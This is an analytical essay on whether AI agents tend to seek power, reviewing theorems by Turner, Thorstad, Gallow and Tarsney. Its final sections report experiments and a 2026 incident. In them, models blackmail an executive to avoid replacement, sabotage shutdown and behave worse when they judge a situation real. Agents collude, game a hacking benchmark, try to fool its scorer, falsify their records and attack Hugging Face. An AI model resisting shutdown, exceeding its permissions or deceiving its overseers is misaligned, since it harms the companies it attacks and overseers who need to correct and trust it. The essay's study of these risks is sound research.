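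The imbalance can be much greater. Turner and colleagues consider the video game Pac-Man, keeping its rules but allowing any reward function. A player next to a ghost can die, which leads to a single "game over" state, or survive and reach thousands of other states. Most reward functions favour surviving, even though few of them resemble the game's real scoring system. Keeping options open can also be harmless or even desirable. The same theorems suggest that a robot crossing a room would tend not to smash a vase straight away, because this would reduce what it could do later.

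More POWER is not always worth having, either. In another example, with rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, and going north-east leads to one with a POWER of 2/3. Yet going north-east is optimal for two-thirds of the goals drawn this way.

### Dreamland

The example's 20% comes entirely from counting one state on one side and four on the other. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) changes the count by replacing Off with Dreamland, a network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely around Dreamland but can never leave.

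Suppose Dreamland has 16 states, and the agent can still choose the junction with its four end states. Then 16 of the 20 places the agent can end up are in Dreamland, so a patient agent with randomly drawn rewards goes there 80% of the time. The same reasoning that showed most agents would refuse to switch off now shows that most would put themselves out of action.

Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorems with a dilemma. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, then giving AI systems a Dreamland is an easy fix for the danger. If they say that a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are much alike and value them similarly, they give up the counting argument. That agent would treat Dreamland much like a single Off state, so we can't infer much about whether agents will avoid Off from the fact that it is only one state.

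Defenders would do better to choose the second option. A paperclip maximiser would give every dream state the same low reward, since none of them contains more paperclips than the others, so building a Dreamland wouldn't make anyone safer. In the example, this means making a single draw for all 16 dream states, which cuts the agent's chance of going there from 80% back to 20%. But the four remaining end states may need the same correction. If the agent doesn't care about the differences between them, they should share a draw too, which raises its chance of going to the Dreamland to 50%.

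So the percentages depend on which differences between outcomes an agent cares about, and the theorems don't settle that. Most useful goals plausibly distinguish among many things an AI could do while running but very few it could do while off. If so, most AI systems with such goals would have some reason to stay on, but the claim about goals needs its own defence.

### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

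Thorstad also objects that the theorems don't show that agents are likely to seek power to a catastrophic degree, which they would have to do to support the argument that AI will disempower humanity. They more directly support the claim that an AI already pursuing a catastrophic goal would resist attempts to shut it down. That would help to explain why people might fail to stop such an AI, but not why it would have such a goal.

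Turner and colleagues try to bridge this gap by extrapolating from their results. They conjecture that very patient agents will tend to accumulate resources, "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They don't prove this, and they acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand if, when or why POWER-seeking policies disempower others. Their model could hardly show it, since it contains only one agent.

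Thorstad considers two defences of the conjecture. The first is that an agent needs resources to keep its options open, and has to stop people from closing them off. Following Gallow, he replies that disempowering humanity could also close off options, because the agent would have fewer others to interact with. And an agent's preference for keeping its options open need not be strong enough to make it cause a catastrophe. The second defence is that the theorems are about seeking power. But in the theorems, having POWER means being well placed to achieve goals, and an agent that wanted to save the whales would seek that too.

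An earlier model goes further towards showing how people might lose out. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, divide the universe into regions, one of which can stand for the region where humans live. As Thorstad sets out the model, an agent has preferences about the state of each region and maximises their sum. At each step it decides how to share out its resources and what to do in each region. Some plans are "cheap lunches", which return at least the resources the agent puts into a region and sometimes more. The model yields three theorems:

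- If an agent is indifferent to a region, taking a compatible cheap lunch there never makes an optimal plan worse.
- If the extra resources would let it achieve more elsewhere, every optimal plan extracts resources from that region.
- If it does care about the region, but no change there could matter to it by more than an amount $c$, the same is true whenever the gain elsewhere exceeds $c$.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a universe made of bits. Burning a bit gives the agent one unit of energy, which it can use to restore a spent bit elsewhere. Suppose the agent values each intact bit at 1 in the human region and at 3 in another region. Each time it burns a bit in the human region to restore one in the other, it gains a net 2 for each remaining step, so it continues until there are no bits left to burn or none left to restore. Stripping the human region in this way is much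 closer to disempowerment than refusing to switch off.

But the result depends on those weights, which are an input to the model. If the agent values the bits in the human region at 10, the same theorems imply that it will take energy from elsewhere and spend it there. Thorstad points out that we could expect designers to choose a high weight. He finds it unsurprising that an agent treats badly what it doesn't care about.

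Benson-Tilsen and Soares partially answer this by arguing that a high weight might not help. The agent would still rearrange the human region to suit its own preferences, which probably wouldn't match human preferences because those are so complicated. Thorstad replies that this may be true, but their theorems don't establish it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares have a stronger case when the AI is indifferent to people. Anyone who expects such an AI to leave humans alone has to explain why taking their resources wouldn't be worthwhile.

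### Shuffled values and real training

Finally, Thorstad objects that we learn little about what an agent will do by shuffling its values, because the agent acts on the values it has. The number of possible arrangements would matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with a different one.

He gives the example of meeting an old lady who needs help crossing the street. He values helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. There are 24 ways to assign these values to the four outcomes, and 18 of them make some crime the best choice. That doesn't mean he had a 75% chance of becoming a criminal, because his upbringing and his capacity to learn made some assignments far more likely than others. He expects the same to be true of a capable AI, even if its training is far from perfect.

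Turner and colleagues partly concede the point. They expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking when nothing else is known, but note that designers try to choose a good one. They add that a reward function without bad incentives may be hard to find. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, which uses its own definitions of power, similarly warns that theorems give only limited support to instrumental convergence if they rest on substantial assumptions about goals or environments.

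Later work has tried to bring the theorems closer to real systems. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that agents act optimally. It covers any procedure that chooses based on an adjustable setting, such as a reward function. The procedure is retargetable if shuffling the setting can switch its choice from one set of outcomes, $A$, to another, $B$. If every setting that leads to $A$ has $n$ shuffled versions that lead to $B$, and no two of those settings share any of these versions, then at least $n$ times as many settings lead to $B$ as to $A$.

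This gives a more specific bound than "at least half". With one way to stop and four ways to carry on, $n$ is 4, so among the settings that favour either stopping or carrying on, at least 80% favour carrying on. Turner and Tadepalli get the same figure for the opening of the video game Montezuma's Revenge by comparing one of the player's five possible moves with the other four.

Their result is general enough to cover even a procedure that picks among the five moves at random, which nobody would say wants power. It also supports the Dreamland objection, because an agent that chooses by reward between 16 dream states and four other end states is retargetable with $n=4$, this time in favour of Dreamland.

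Turner and Tadepalli give a reason to expect the tendency to keep options open to grow with ability. DQN, an early learning algorithm, is too weak to find a way out of the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so no choice of reward can get it to leave. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better, can learn to go wherever it is rewarded for going. They argued in 2022 that the reinforcement learning agents of the time, which learned by trial and error from rewards, were safe in this respect only because they couldn't learn the complex actions needed to resist their designers. This is a plausible reason to worry more about capable systems, but we can't infer from it which rewards developers will choose. Turner and Tadepalli themselves say that the results aren't concerning for an AI aligned with human interests.

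A footnote in the 2022 paper cites Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, from the same year. In it he argues that reward is a signal that changes a network during training, and that the trained network won't necessarily pursue reward in new situations. If he is right, a theorem about the best policy for a reward function doesn't directly predict what a system trained on that reward will do.

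Turner and Tadepalli suggest a way around this. A highly capable agent may develop its own goals during training, and different rewards would probably instil different goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. In that case, most reward settings would still produce agents that tend to seek power. They call this speculation, and Thorstad replies that it goes well beyond what they have proved. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), still warns, cautiously, that highly retargetable training "may" eventually produce agents that seek power over humans.

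Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, add training to the model. They assume that the agent has learned one of the goals for which its behaviour in training would have been optimal. Often more than one goal fits. In the game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end, so "get the coin" and "get to the end" both fitted its behaviour. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

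Suppose the trained agent faces a new situation, where it can shut down or carry on. Its training doesn't determine how it values states it has never visited, so shuffling the rewards for those states produces another goal consistent with its training. In this model, the agent collects the reward for shutting down only once, but it can return to some other states repeatedly. Suppose shutting down is worth 10, and another state is worth 4 per visit and counts as two visits after discounting. The agent shuts down, because 10 is more than 8. If we swap the two rewards, shutting down is worth 4 and the other state is worth 20 in total, so the agent carries on. If there are $n$ states like this one, swaps turn each goal that favours shutting down into $n$ goals that favour carrying on. At least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals with a preference either way therefore favour carrying on, which is 80% for four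 states and 99% for 99.

Of the two extensions, this one comes closer to answering Thorstad's point about training, since it counts only goals that training could have produced. But it makes the strong assumptions that the agent is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training, and that the new situation can't lead to any state it met in training. Under these assumptions, training has no influence on what the agent wants in the new situation, so even an agent that had accepted shutdown a million times in training would be no more likely to accept it now. Thorstad denies this, and CoinRun seems to support him. The agent there learned the wrong lesson, but it still applied it when the coin moved, instead of acting on a goal picked at random. Krakovna and Kramar list both assumptions among their simplifications and call for research on how likely they are to hold.

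## What can be predicted about an agent whose goals are unknown

Suppose we know only that an advanced AI will rationally pursue its desires, which could be anything. Two philosophers accept this premise for the sake of argument and ask what we could predict about the AI's behaviour. Gallow finds three tendencies, none of them towards survival or resources as such. Christian Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds that almost any agent would want certain kinds of power, but that knowing this often won't help us predict what it will do.

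### Better than one in *n*

Gallow describes an agent's desires with a function $D$ that scores each possible world $W$ by how well it satisfies the agent. A world is a whole course of history, including what the agent does. Since we know nothing about the agent's desires, he treats each score as a random draw. The draws have the same average, and each is as likely to fall a given distance above it as below it. They are also independent, so we can't infer how much the agent likes one world from how much it likes another.

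He counts an act as convergent if an agent with random desires would choose it more than 1 time in $n$ from a menu of $n$ acts. This is a low bar, since an act that the agent picks 2% of the time from a menu of 100 would clear it.

In a one-off choice between two acts, random desires are equally likely to favour either one. So if an AI could only exterminate humanity or leave it alone, extermination would have a 50% chance under this model. The chance can fall as more acts become available, but Gallow proves that with $n$ acts it is always at least $1/2^{n-1}$, which is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four.

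These figures depend on how we count the options, as do the percentages in Thorstad's Dreamland example. If we list a million ways of leaving humanity alone as separate acts, the chance of extermination could be tiny.

### Three biases

With three or more acts to choose from, an agent with random desires is more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. Let $P_A(W)$ be the probability that an act $A$ leads to world $W$. If the draws follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the act's expected utility is

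$$\sigma\sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}$$

Suppose one act leads to a single world for certain, another is a coin toss between two worlds, and a third is an even gamble among four. The square root of the sum of the squared probabilities is 1 for the certain act, 0.71 for the coin toss and 0.5 for the four-way gamble. Averaging several randomly drawn values tends to give a middling result, so the certain act is the most likely to be the best and also the most likely to be the worst. It is the best 38% of the time, compared with 33% for the coin toss and 29% for the four-way gamble. These percentages match an illustration of Gallow's.

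He doesn't think this bias favours the items on Bostrom's list. An agent can't easily foresee what it will choose once it is more intelligent, so if anything, cognitive enhancement leaves more to chance. The bias doesn't clearly favour getting rid of people either. A world without them might be more predictable, but the outcome of an attempt to kill them all would depend on how they responded.

The agent is also more likely to choose acts that give it more choices later. Suppose there are ten prizes, one a day. Each day the agent either takes that day's prize, which ends the game, or waits for the next. If its desires for the prizes are independent draws from the same distribution, the first prize has a 10% chance of being its favourite, so there is a 90% chance that the agent waits on the first day. This is true whether the agent fixes a plan at the start or decides each day while predicting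 what it will do later. In more complicated games, the size of the bias towards keeping more choices may differ between these two kinds of agent.

Finally, the agent is more likely than not to preserve its desires, at least in many simple decisions. Suppose it will later choose between $a$ and $b$, but could first adopt new desires that would make it choose $a$. If it keeps its desires, it can choose between a world with $a$ and a world with $b$, whereas changing them leads to a single world, in which it has new desires and $a$. If the values it assigns to these three worlds are independent draws from the same distribution, each world is equally likely to be the one it values most, so it keeps its desires two-thirds of the time. This assumes that the agent judges the future by its current desires, which is the assumption at issue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*.

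A bias of this kind can be very weak. Gallow points out that people asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, because they like round numbers, but are still very unlikely to pick 500,000,000. Similarly, an AI could be more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening without being likely to do either.

### Russian roulette

An agent biased towards having more choices may not be biased towards staying alive. Gallow gives the example of an agent that can either take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives the roulette, it gets the same choice again, so only the riskier option can lead to more choices.

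If the game is limited to nine rounds, the agent has ten possible plans. It can take the safe option at once or plan to play anywhere from one to nine rounds. Nine of the ten plans begin with pulling the trigger, so an agent equally likely to choose any of them would pull it 90% of the time, even though playing all nine rounds would give it only a 19% chance of surviving. An agent that chooses this way is biased towards acts that could lead to more choices, even if those acts could also leave it with none.

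For similar reasons, the agent need not want to remove people who might threaten its future choices. Other agents tend to force decisions on an agent, so it might have fewer choices to make in a world without humans. Gallow concludes that the three biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome, and that we need to study what AI systems want.

### An agent with a motor

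Critics of an early draft objected that none of the examples contained anything like a resource or a technology. An agent acquires these to improve its position later, but the 50% result compares one complete plan with another. One critic imagined an agent that makes a million small edits to the world and can use its first step to acquire technology that makes all the later edits ten times larger. An agent with random desires is as likely to favour any particular plan that starts with the technology as any particular plan that doesn't. But almost all the *best* plans might still start with it, which is what instrumental convergence predicts.

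Gallow replied that two of his biases have opposite effects here. Acquiring technology may open up more plans, but it may also leave more to chance, and he didn't know which effect would be stronger. The critic answered that we could make the world fully predictable and keep the number of available actions the same, so that neither bias would apply.

Other critics rejected the assumption that the draws are independent. People who like a world with 1,000 paperclips will probably like one with 1,001 about as much. If we expect similar worlds to have similar values, we can infer a lot about one world's value from the values of its neighbours.

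The objection about technology depends on this one. Suppose an agent has three moves to set a dial that starts at 0. On each move it can turn the dial one notch left, turn it one notch right or leave it alone. It can also spend its first move installing a motor, after which every turn moves the dial ten notches. It therefore has four possible first moves, each with nine possible continuations, which makes 36 possible histories. If the value it places on each history is drawn independently from the same distribution, it is equally likely to make each of the four first moves, so the probability that it installs the motor is one in four.

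Now suppose the agent cares only about getting the dial as close as possible to a target, which is equally likely to be any whole number from −100 to 100. It can reach any number from −3 to 3 without the motor, and −20, −10, 0, 10 or 20 with it. Installing the motor is now the best first move for 188 of the 201 targets, or 94%.

The same assumption matters in Russian roulette. If the agent valued equally all the outcomes in which it survives, it would play only if it preferred to die. With random desires, it would then play half the time instead of 90%. So the bias towards risking its life would disappear, though this alone wouldn't create a bias towards protecting it.

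The critics seem right that independent draws are a poor model of an agent that wants to change the world in a particular way. But Gallow could fairly ask what model they would use instead, since he aimed to assume as little as possible about the agent's desires. The example with targets assumes that the agent cares only about where the dial ends up and that most targets are far away. If all the targets were between −3 and 3, the agent would never need the motor.

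### Power as a set of lotteries

Tarsney assumes that any assignment of utilities to outcomes is as likely as the same utilities shuffled among them, that no assignment is ruled out in advance, and that the agent has some preference among the outcomes. He doesn't assume independent draws. He then defines an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries, where a lottery gives each possible outcome a probability.

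Suppose a plot of land will become a park, a school or a factory, each with probability one-third, and the agent has no influence over which. If the agent moves to a better position, it can either leave these odds alone or guarantee the park. It still has the original lottery available, along with some new ones. This relation between the two positions is called *inclusion*.

Tarsney proves that a random agent is more likely than not to choose a position that is better in this sense. An agent that likes the park more than the average of the three outcomes will choose the better position. Any other agent is indifferent, so Tarsney assumes it is equally likely to choose either position. If half of all agents like the park more than that average, 75% choose the better position.

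Now suppose the agent could instead raise the probability of any outcome to one-half, leaving one-quarter for each of the others. It can then improve on the even odds whichever outcome it prefers. This is an example of *interiority*, in which the old set of lotteries lies inside the new one with room on every side. Tarsney proves that a random agent will choose the better position in such cases with probability one.

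The agent would even take a risk to reach the better position. If it values the three outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0, its expected utility is 0.5 with even odds and 0.625 in the better position. It would therefore accept up to a 20% risk of its least favourite outcome to get there.

Tarsney admits that these results are elementary, but they offer some support for several items on Bostrom's list. An agent that survives can usually get the same lottery by doing nothing as it would get if it were destroyed, and it has other options too. An agent that learns something for free can ignore it, so it keeps all its old options. I. J. Good proved a closely related theorem, that free information never lowers expected utility. Money, energy and compute, the processing capacity AI runs on, might help an agent whatever it wants, but Tarsney considers this link more tenuous because few resources are useful for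 every goal.

Tarsney can support survival as an instrumental goal, which Gallow couldn't, because Tarsney describes outcomes less finely. In Gallow's framework, dying and staying alive but doing nothing lead to different worlds, and the agent might care which one it gets. Since no two acts in that framework can lead to the same world, one act's lotteries can never include another's, and Tarsney's results about inclusion and interiority don't apply.

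Tarsney's approach suits an agent like the paperclip maximiser, which values survival only as a means. But this assumes we know that the agent's goals are about results in the world and not about its own existence or conduct. He acknowledges that an agent might have a strong aversion to seeking power, in which case we couldn't be certain what it would do. He suggests that if we know nothing about its desires, an aversion to power is no more likely than an attraction to it, so random agents might still choose power more often than not, but he leaves this for further research.

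### Easy-to-please and hard-to-please agents

Inclusion and interiority can seldom rank an agent's real options, because almost every choice rules out something that another would allow. To compare more positions, Tarsney considers how much the agent can influence outcomes, regardless of which ones. For example, suppose one position offers a 60% chance of a park, with a little room to adjust all the odds, and another offers a fixed 60% chance of a school. In both, the other two outcomes have a 20% chance each. If we swap the labels "park" and "school" in the second position, its lottery lies inside the set of lotteries available from the first. A random agent is as likely to want a park as a school, so the extra room makes it more likely to choose the first position, although an agent that badly wants a school will still choose the second.

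A more ambitious approach would give every position a score for power and predict that agents will tend to choose positions with higher scores. Turner and colleagues' POWER measure provides such scores, but only after someone chooses a distribution of goals. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking can work for every distribution that meets his conditions.

His proof uses two kinds of power that are hard to compare. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can veto any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, leaving the other nine to share the remaining 75% equally. An easy-to-please agent likes nine of the ten outcomes, and a hard-to-please agent likes only one. The table gives each agent's chance of getting an outcome it likes.

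| Agent | With the veto | With the power to favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 100% | 92% |
| Hard to please | 11% | 25% |

The easy-to-please agent wants the veto, while the hard-to-please agent wants to favour the one outcome it likes. Almost all random agents will therefore choose the veto if almost all are easy to please, and the other position if almost all are hard to please. Both cases are possible under Tarsney's conditions, so no single ranking can predict the choice in both. To predict it, we would have to know something about the agent's desires or the process that produced them.

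### An agent that could win everything

An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome with certainty, so it wouldn't have to choose between these two kinds of power. It could avoid every outcome it disliked and guarantee its favourite. No expected utility maximiser would prefer any other position, whether it was easy or hard to please. Absolute power is unlikely in practice, but Tarsney shows that near-absolute power would be almost as attractive, because small changes in the odds make only small differences to expected utility.

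An agent still has to compare this power with what it already has. Suppose the ten outcomes are equally likely, and the agent can bid for absolute power but will get an outcome it dislikes if the bid fails. Without bidding, the hard-to-please agent has a 10% chance of getting what it wants, so it will bid if the chance of success is above 10%. The easy-to-please agent already has a 90% chance, so it will bid only if the chance of success is above 90%. Both would make a bid that was 95% likely to succeed, but only the hard-to-please agent would make one that was 50% likely to. If the easy-to-please agent already had the veto, it would have no reason to bid.

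Tarsney expects most agents that have a good chance of gaining nearly all power to find it tempting, unless their prospects are already very good or pursuing power has very large downsides.

The prediction is much weaker in a multipolar world, where many actors are powerful but none can dominate the rest. Tarsney's example is today's human world, where even the most powerful people can't hope for anything like absolute power, and pursuing more power is risky and can mean giving up a quiet, private life. In the example with ten outcomes, neither agent would make a bid with a 5% chance of success. Smaller gains in power would often involve trade-offs like the one between the veto and the power to favour one outcome, where an agent's choice depends on what it wants.

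So we can predict much more about an AI like the superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, which could defeat everyone else, than about Carlsmith's APS systems, whose lead over people could be far smaller. How far ahead a single AI could get depends on technology and on its rivals, so no theorem about random desires can settle it. But Tarsney adds that the exact probability of power-seeking may not matter much for deciding whether to worry, since even a 50% chance that the first superintelligence would seek power would be more than enough reason to.

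## Which goals trained AI systems acquire in practice

AI systems get their goals from training, so the random desires that Gallow and Tarsney study are at best a starting point for predicting those goals. A modern AI system is a network with a huge number of adjustable settings. During training, an automatic procedure changes these settings a little at a time so that the system does more of whatever earns a high reward. Developers choose the reward and the training situations, but they don't write a goal into the system, so it may not acquire the one they intended.

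### Wrong rewards and wrong lessons

Reward misspecification happens when developers reward something other than what they want. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the old example of an agent that played a boat-racing game. The agent earned rewards for collecting targets along the course, so it learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

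In goal misgeneralisation, the reward may be correct, but the system learns a different goal that earned the same reward in training. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It came to value collecting keys as well as opening chests, and in environments with plenty of keys, it gathered them and ignored the chests.

A better reward would have fixed the boat-racing agent but not the key collector, which needed training in environments where collecting keys and opening chests didn't go together. Developers can create such environments only for the differences they think of.

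Neither of these agents was dangerous. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a worse case, in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It gives every living person several tumours, because that is the fastest way to test treatments. Thorstad accepts that errors of both kinds will occur and that some will escape notice, since networks are hard to interpret and a system with the goal of disempowering people would have a reason to hide it. But hoarding keys is a much smaller error than being willing to disempower humanity, and Thorstad doubts that errors will be that large.

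### Counting the goals that fit

Some writers argue that bad goals are likely because there are so many of them. Training responds only to behaviour, so it can't distinguish between goals that lead to the same behaviour. Many goals would make a system behave well in training, and the developers intended only a few of them. They conclude that the system has probably learned one of the others.

This counting argument is most worrying when an AI understands that it is in training, a case Carlsmith examined in a 2023 report, *Scheming AIs*. If such an AI wants paperclips, it has a reason to behave well for now, so that nobody changes its goal before it can act on it. The same is true if it wants stamps, cakes or almost anything else it could pursue later. All these goals would lead to equally good behavior in training, and hardly any of them are good for people.

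Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn anything. Suppose a network has learned to sort 1,000 photographs into cats and dogs, and we show it ten new ones. There are 1,024 ways to label the new photographs, all consistent with perfect answers on the old ones, but only 11 get at least nine right. If every labeling were equally likely, we would expect the network to do no better than a coin toss, yet trained networks usually do far better. Belrose and Pope conclude that we can't treat every possibility that fits the training as equally likely. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem about trained agents assumes that every goal that fits the training is equally likely.

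Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted settings of the network rather than ways of labelling photographs. Far more settings produce simple patterns than complicated ones, which helps explain why networks handle new photographs well. If we count goals this way, the result depends on whether pursuing the goal the developers intended is simpler than pursuing a different goal while acting as if it were the intended one. Nobody knows how to measure this for a real system.

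The comparison with photographs also has a weakness, because the ten new photographs are much like the first 1,000, whereas misgeneralisation is a problem in situations that differ from training. When researchers moved the coin in CoinRun, the agent could still run and jump, but it ran to the wrong place. Belrose and Pope seem right that the number of bad goals tells us very little by itself. Without the counting argument, though, we have no estimate of the risk, so we can't conclude that it is low.

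### Systems that know what people mean

Russell's cancer example depends on the system taking its instructions literally. Thorstad thinks this would be a serious danger if developers had to express goals as simple formulas, but sees no reason to assume that a superintelligence would understand people so poorly. He cites Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini (2023), who point out that language models already show a good understanding of morality, which makes them much less prone to exploit a badly worded goal.

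Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he describes as far from the best, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies. He then asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up its research, and it refused, on the grounds that the point was to save lives and reduce suffering.

He argues similarly that broad training leaves less room for misgeneralisation. A simple agent that has only seen one game may well confuse keys with chests. A system trained on text from nearly every area of human knowledge has met many more situations in which different goals call for different actions, so there are fewer wrong lessons it could have learned. He adds that no known case of misgeneralisation comes close to what the argument for catastrophe requires.

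If language models understand ordinary requests, developers no longer have to write everything they care about as a formula, and Russell's example is much less persuasive. But GPT-4o was only answering a question about what it would do. A system can know what its users want and do something else, and understanding the rules well can even help it get around them.

### Two notions of intelligence

Would a system that understood morality also come to care about it? Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for catastrophe can't simply assume that it wouldn't. They reconstruct that case from two premises:

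1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal (the orthogonality thesis).

They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first premise uses it for general intelligence, like a human's but greater, while the second uses it for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding ways to achieve a given goal. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

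If "intelligence" means general intelligence in both premises, the second becomes doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals and revise them. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could ask whether this was worth doing, and Müller and Cannon see no reason why a far more intelligent being couldn't do the same.

If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the first becomes doubtful. AlphaGo plays the board game Go better than any human, but it doesn't threaten anyone because it evaluates only positions on the board. To be dangerous, it would have to realise that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that it could win by bribing its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that could realise such things would never realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. They think any line between the two kinds of thought is arbitrary.

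This distinction may be less arbitrary than they suggest. A program whose goal is to win at Go can use the thought that it can't win when switched off, but it has no use for the thought that other things matter more unless it already cares about some of them. So it might be capable of both thoughts but act only on the first.

Müller and Cannon consider the possibility that an AI sees what is right but has no motivation to do it. They argue that this claim needs its own defence, because several traditions in ethics hold that anyone who really knows what is right will be moved to do it. They add that anyone who can defend the claim no longer needs the orthogonality thesis. That seems correct, but it changes the argument for catastrophe more than it weakens it. The argument would then depend on whether systems that can recognise a moral objection act on it, which researchers can test.

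### Blackmail and shutdown in the laboratory

In 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 models from several developers. In its best-known experiment, a model managed a fictional company's email and had instructions to serve American interests. The emails showed that the company was about to replace the model with one that had a different goal, and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

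The models often wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical before going ahead with it, which suggests that moral understanding is not enough to ensure good behaviour. Some models used blackmail even when their replacement would share their goal. An agent that valued survival only as a means to its goal would have little reason to do this, since its successor could carry on the work. The models may have come to value survival for its own sake, or they may have been acting out a familiar kind of story.

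The scenario was also contrived, since it put the compromising secret and the threat in the same inbox and gave the model few ways to avert the threat other than blackmail. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, the model blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real, but in only 7% of those where it concluded it was in a test. This could mean the model behaves worse when it thinks the stakes are real, which would make tests misleadingly reassuring.

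Palisade Research, a non-profit, tested whether models would let people switch them off. It gave the models a series of simple mathematics problems and warned them partway through that their computer would shut down if they requested the next problem. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When Palisade added an instruction to allow the shutdown, o3 still sabotaged it in 7 of 100.

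Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, suspected that conflicting instructions caused the sabotage. The models were told to finish all the problems, but also to allow a shutdown that would stop them from finishing. When the two researchers read the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same test, they found it trying to complete the task, with little sign that it valued its own survival. After they added a statement that allowing the shutdown took priority over the problems, the sabotage stopped in both Gemini and o3.

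Their result is good evidence that these models weren't attached to staying on, but weaker evidence against instrumental convergence, which doesn't require such an attachment. Omohundro and Bostrom predicted that agents would avoid shutdown because they had problems left to solve. The result suggests that this tendency can be weak enough for one clear sentence to override it. Palisade later tested more models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, and reported that some still interfered with the shutdown despite explicit instructions not to.

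### The attack on Hugging Face

All these experiments used situations that researchers had invented to tempt the models. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models attacked a real company without being asked to. The company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills at the time, with fewer safeguards than it applies to its products.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined what the agents were trying to do. Two of the three researchers work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third works for the research group Redwood Research. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of agents' actions, including the reasoning the agents wrote before acting. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release, and about 5%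 ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

The test, called ExploitGym, gave each agent a target program with a known flaw, which the agent had to use to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. This is impossible for an estimated 30–40% of the targets, which the test's designers hadn't intended. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

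Each agent was meant to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and they sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Within hours they had worked out how to get the flags without doing the tasks. However, they had also read a paper about ExploitGym, which led them to believe that an automatic scorer would check their records and fail any agent that had cheated. Many therefore began looking for ways to fool the scorer, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mostly to find out how the scorer worked.

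OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check the agents expected. It verified only the flag, so the agents could have passed days earlier by submitting what they already had.

Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could give several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
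|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Following an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

About 60% of these agents were mainly trying to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30% were mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' records. Early coverage emphasized the search for answers, with Fortune (2026) reporting in July that the agents were looking through Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would help them pass the test. But many of the agents were already confident that their task had no legitimate answer.

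These figures are rough. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, produced the classifications, and Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check them carefully. They found that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. The agents' written reasoning may not reveal all their motives either. But the agents made little effort to disguise this reasoning, even while trying to falsify the records of their actions, so it was probably fairly candid.

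### Knowing better and carrying on

The agents often recognised that they were doing something wrong, but this rarely stopped them. Some noted that they had permission to attack only the target program, and others asked whether the attack was ethical. Of 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined it. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

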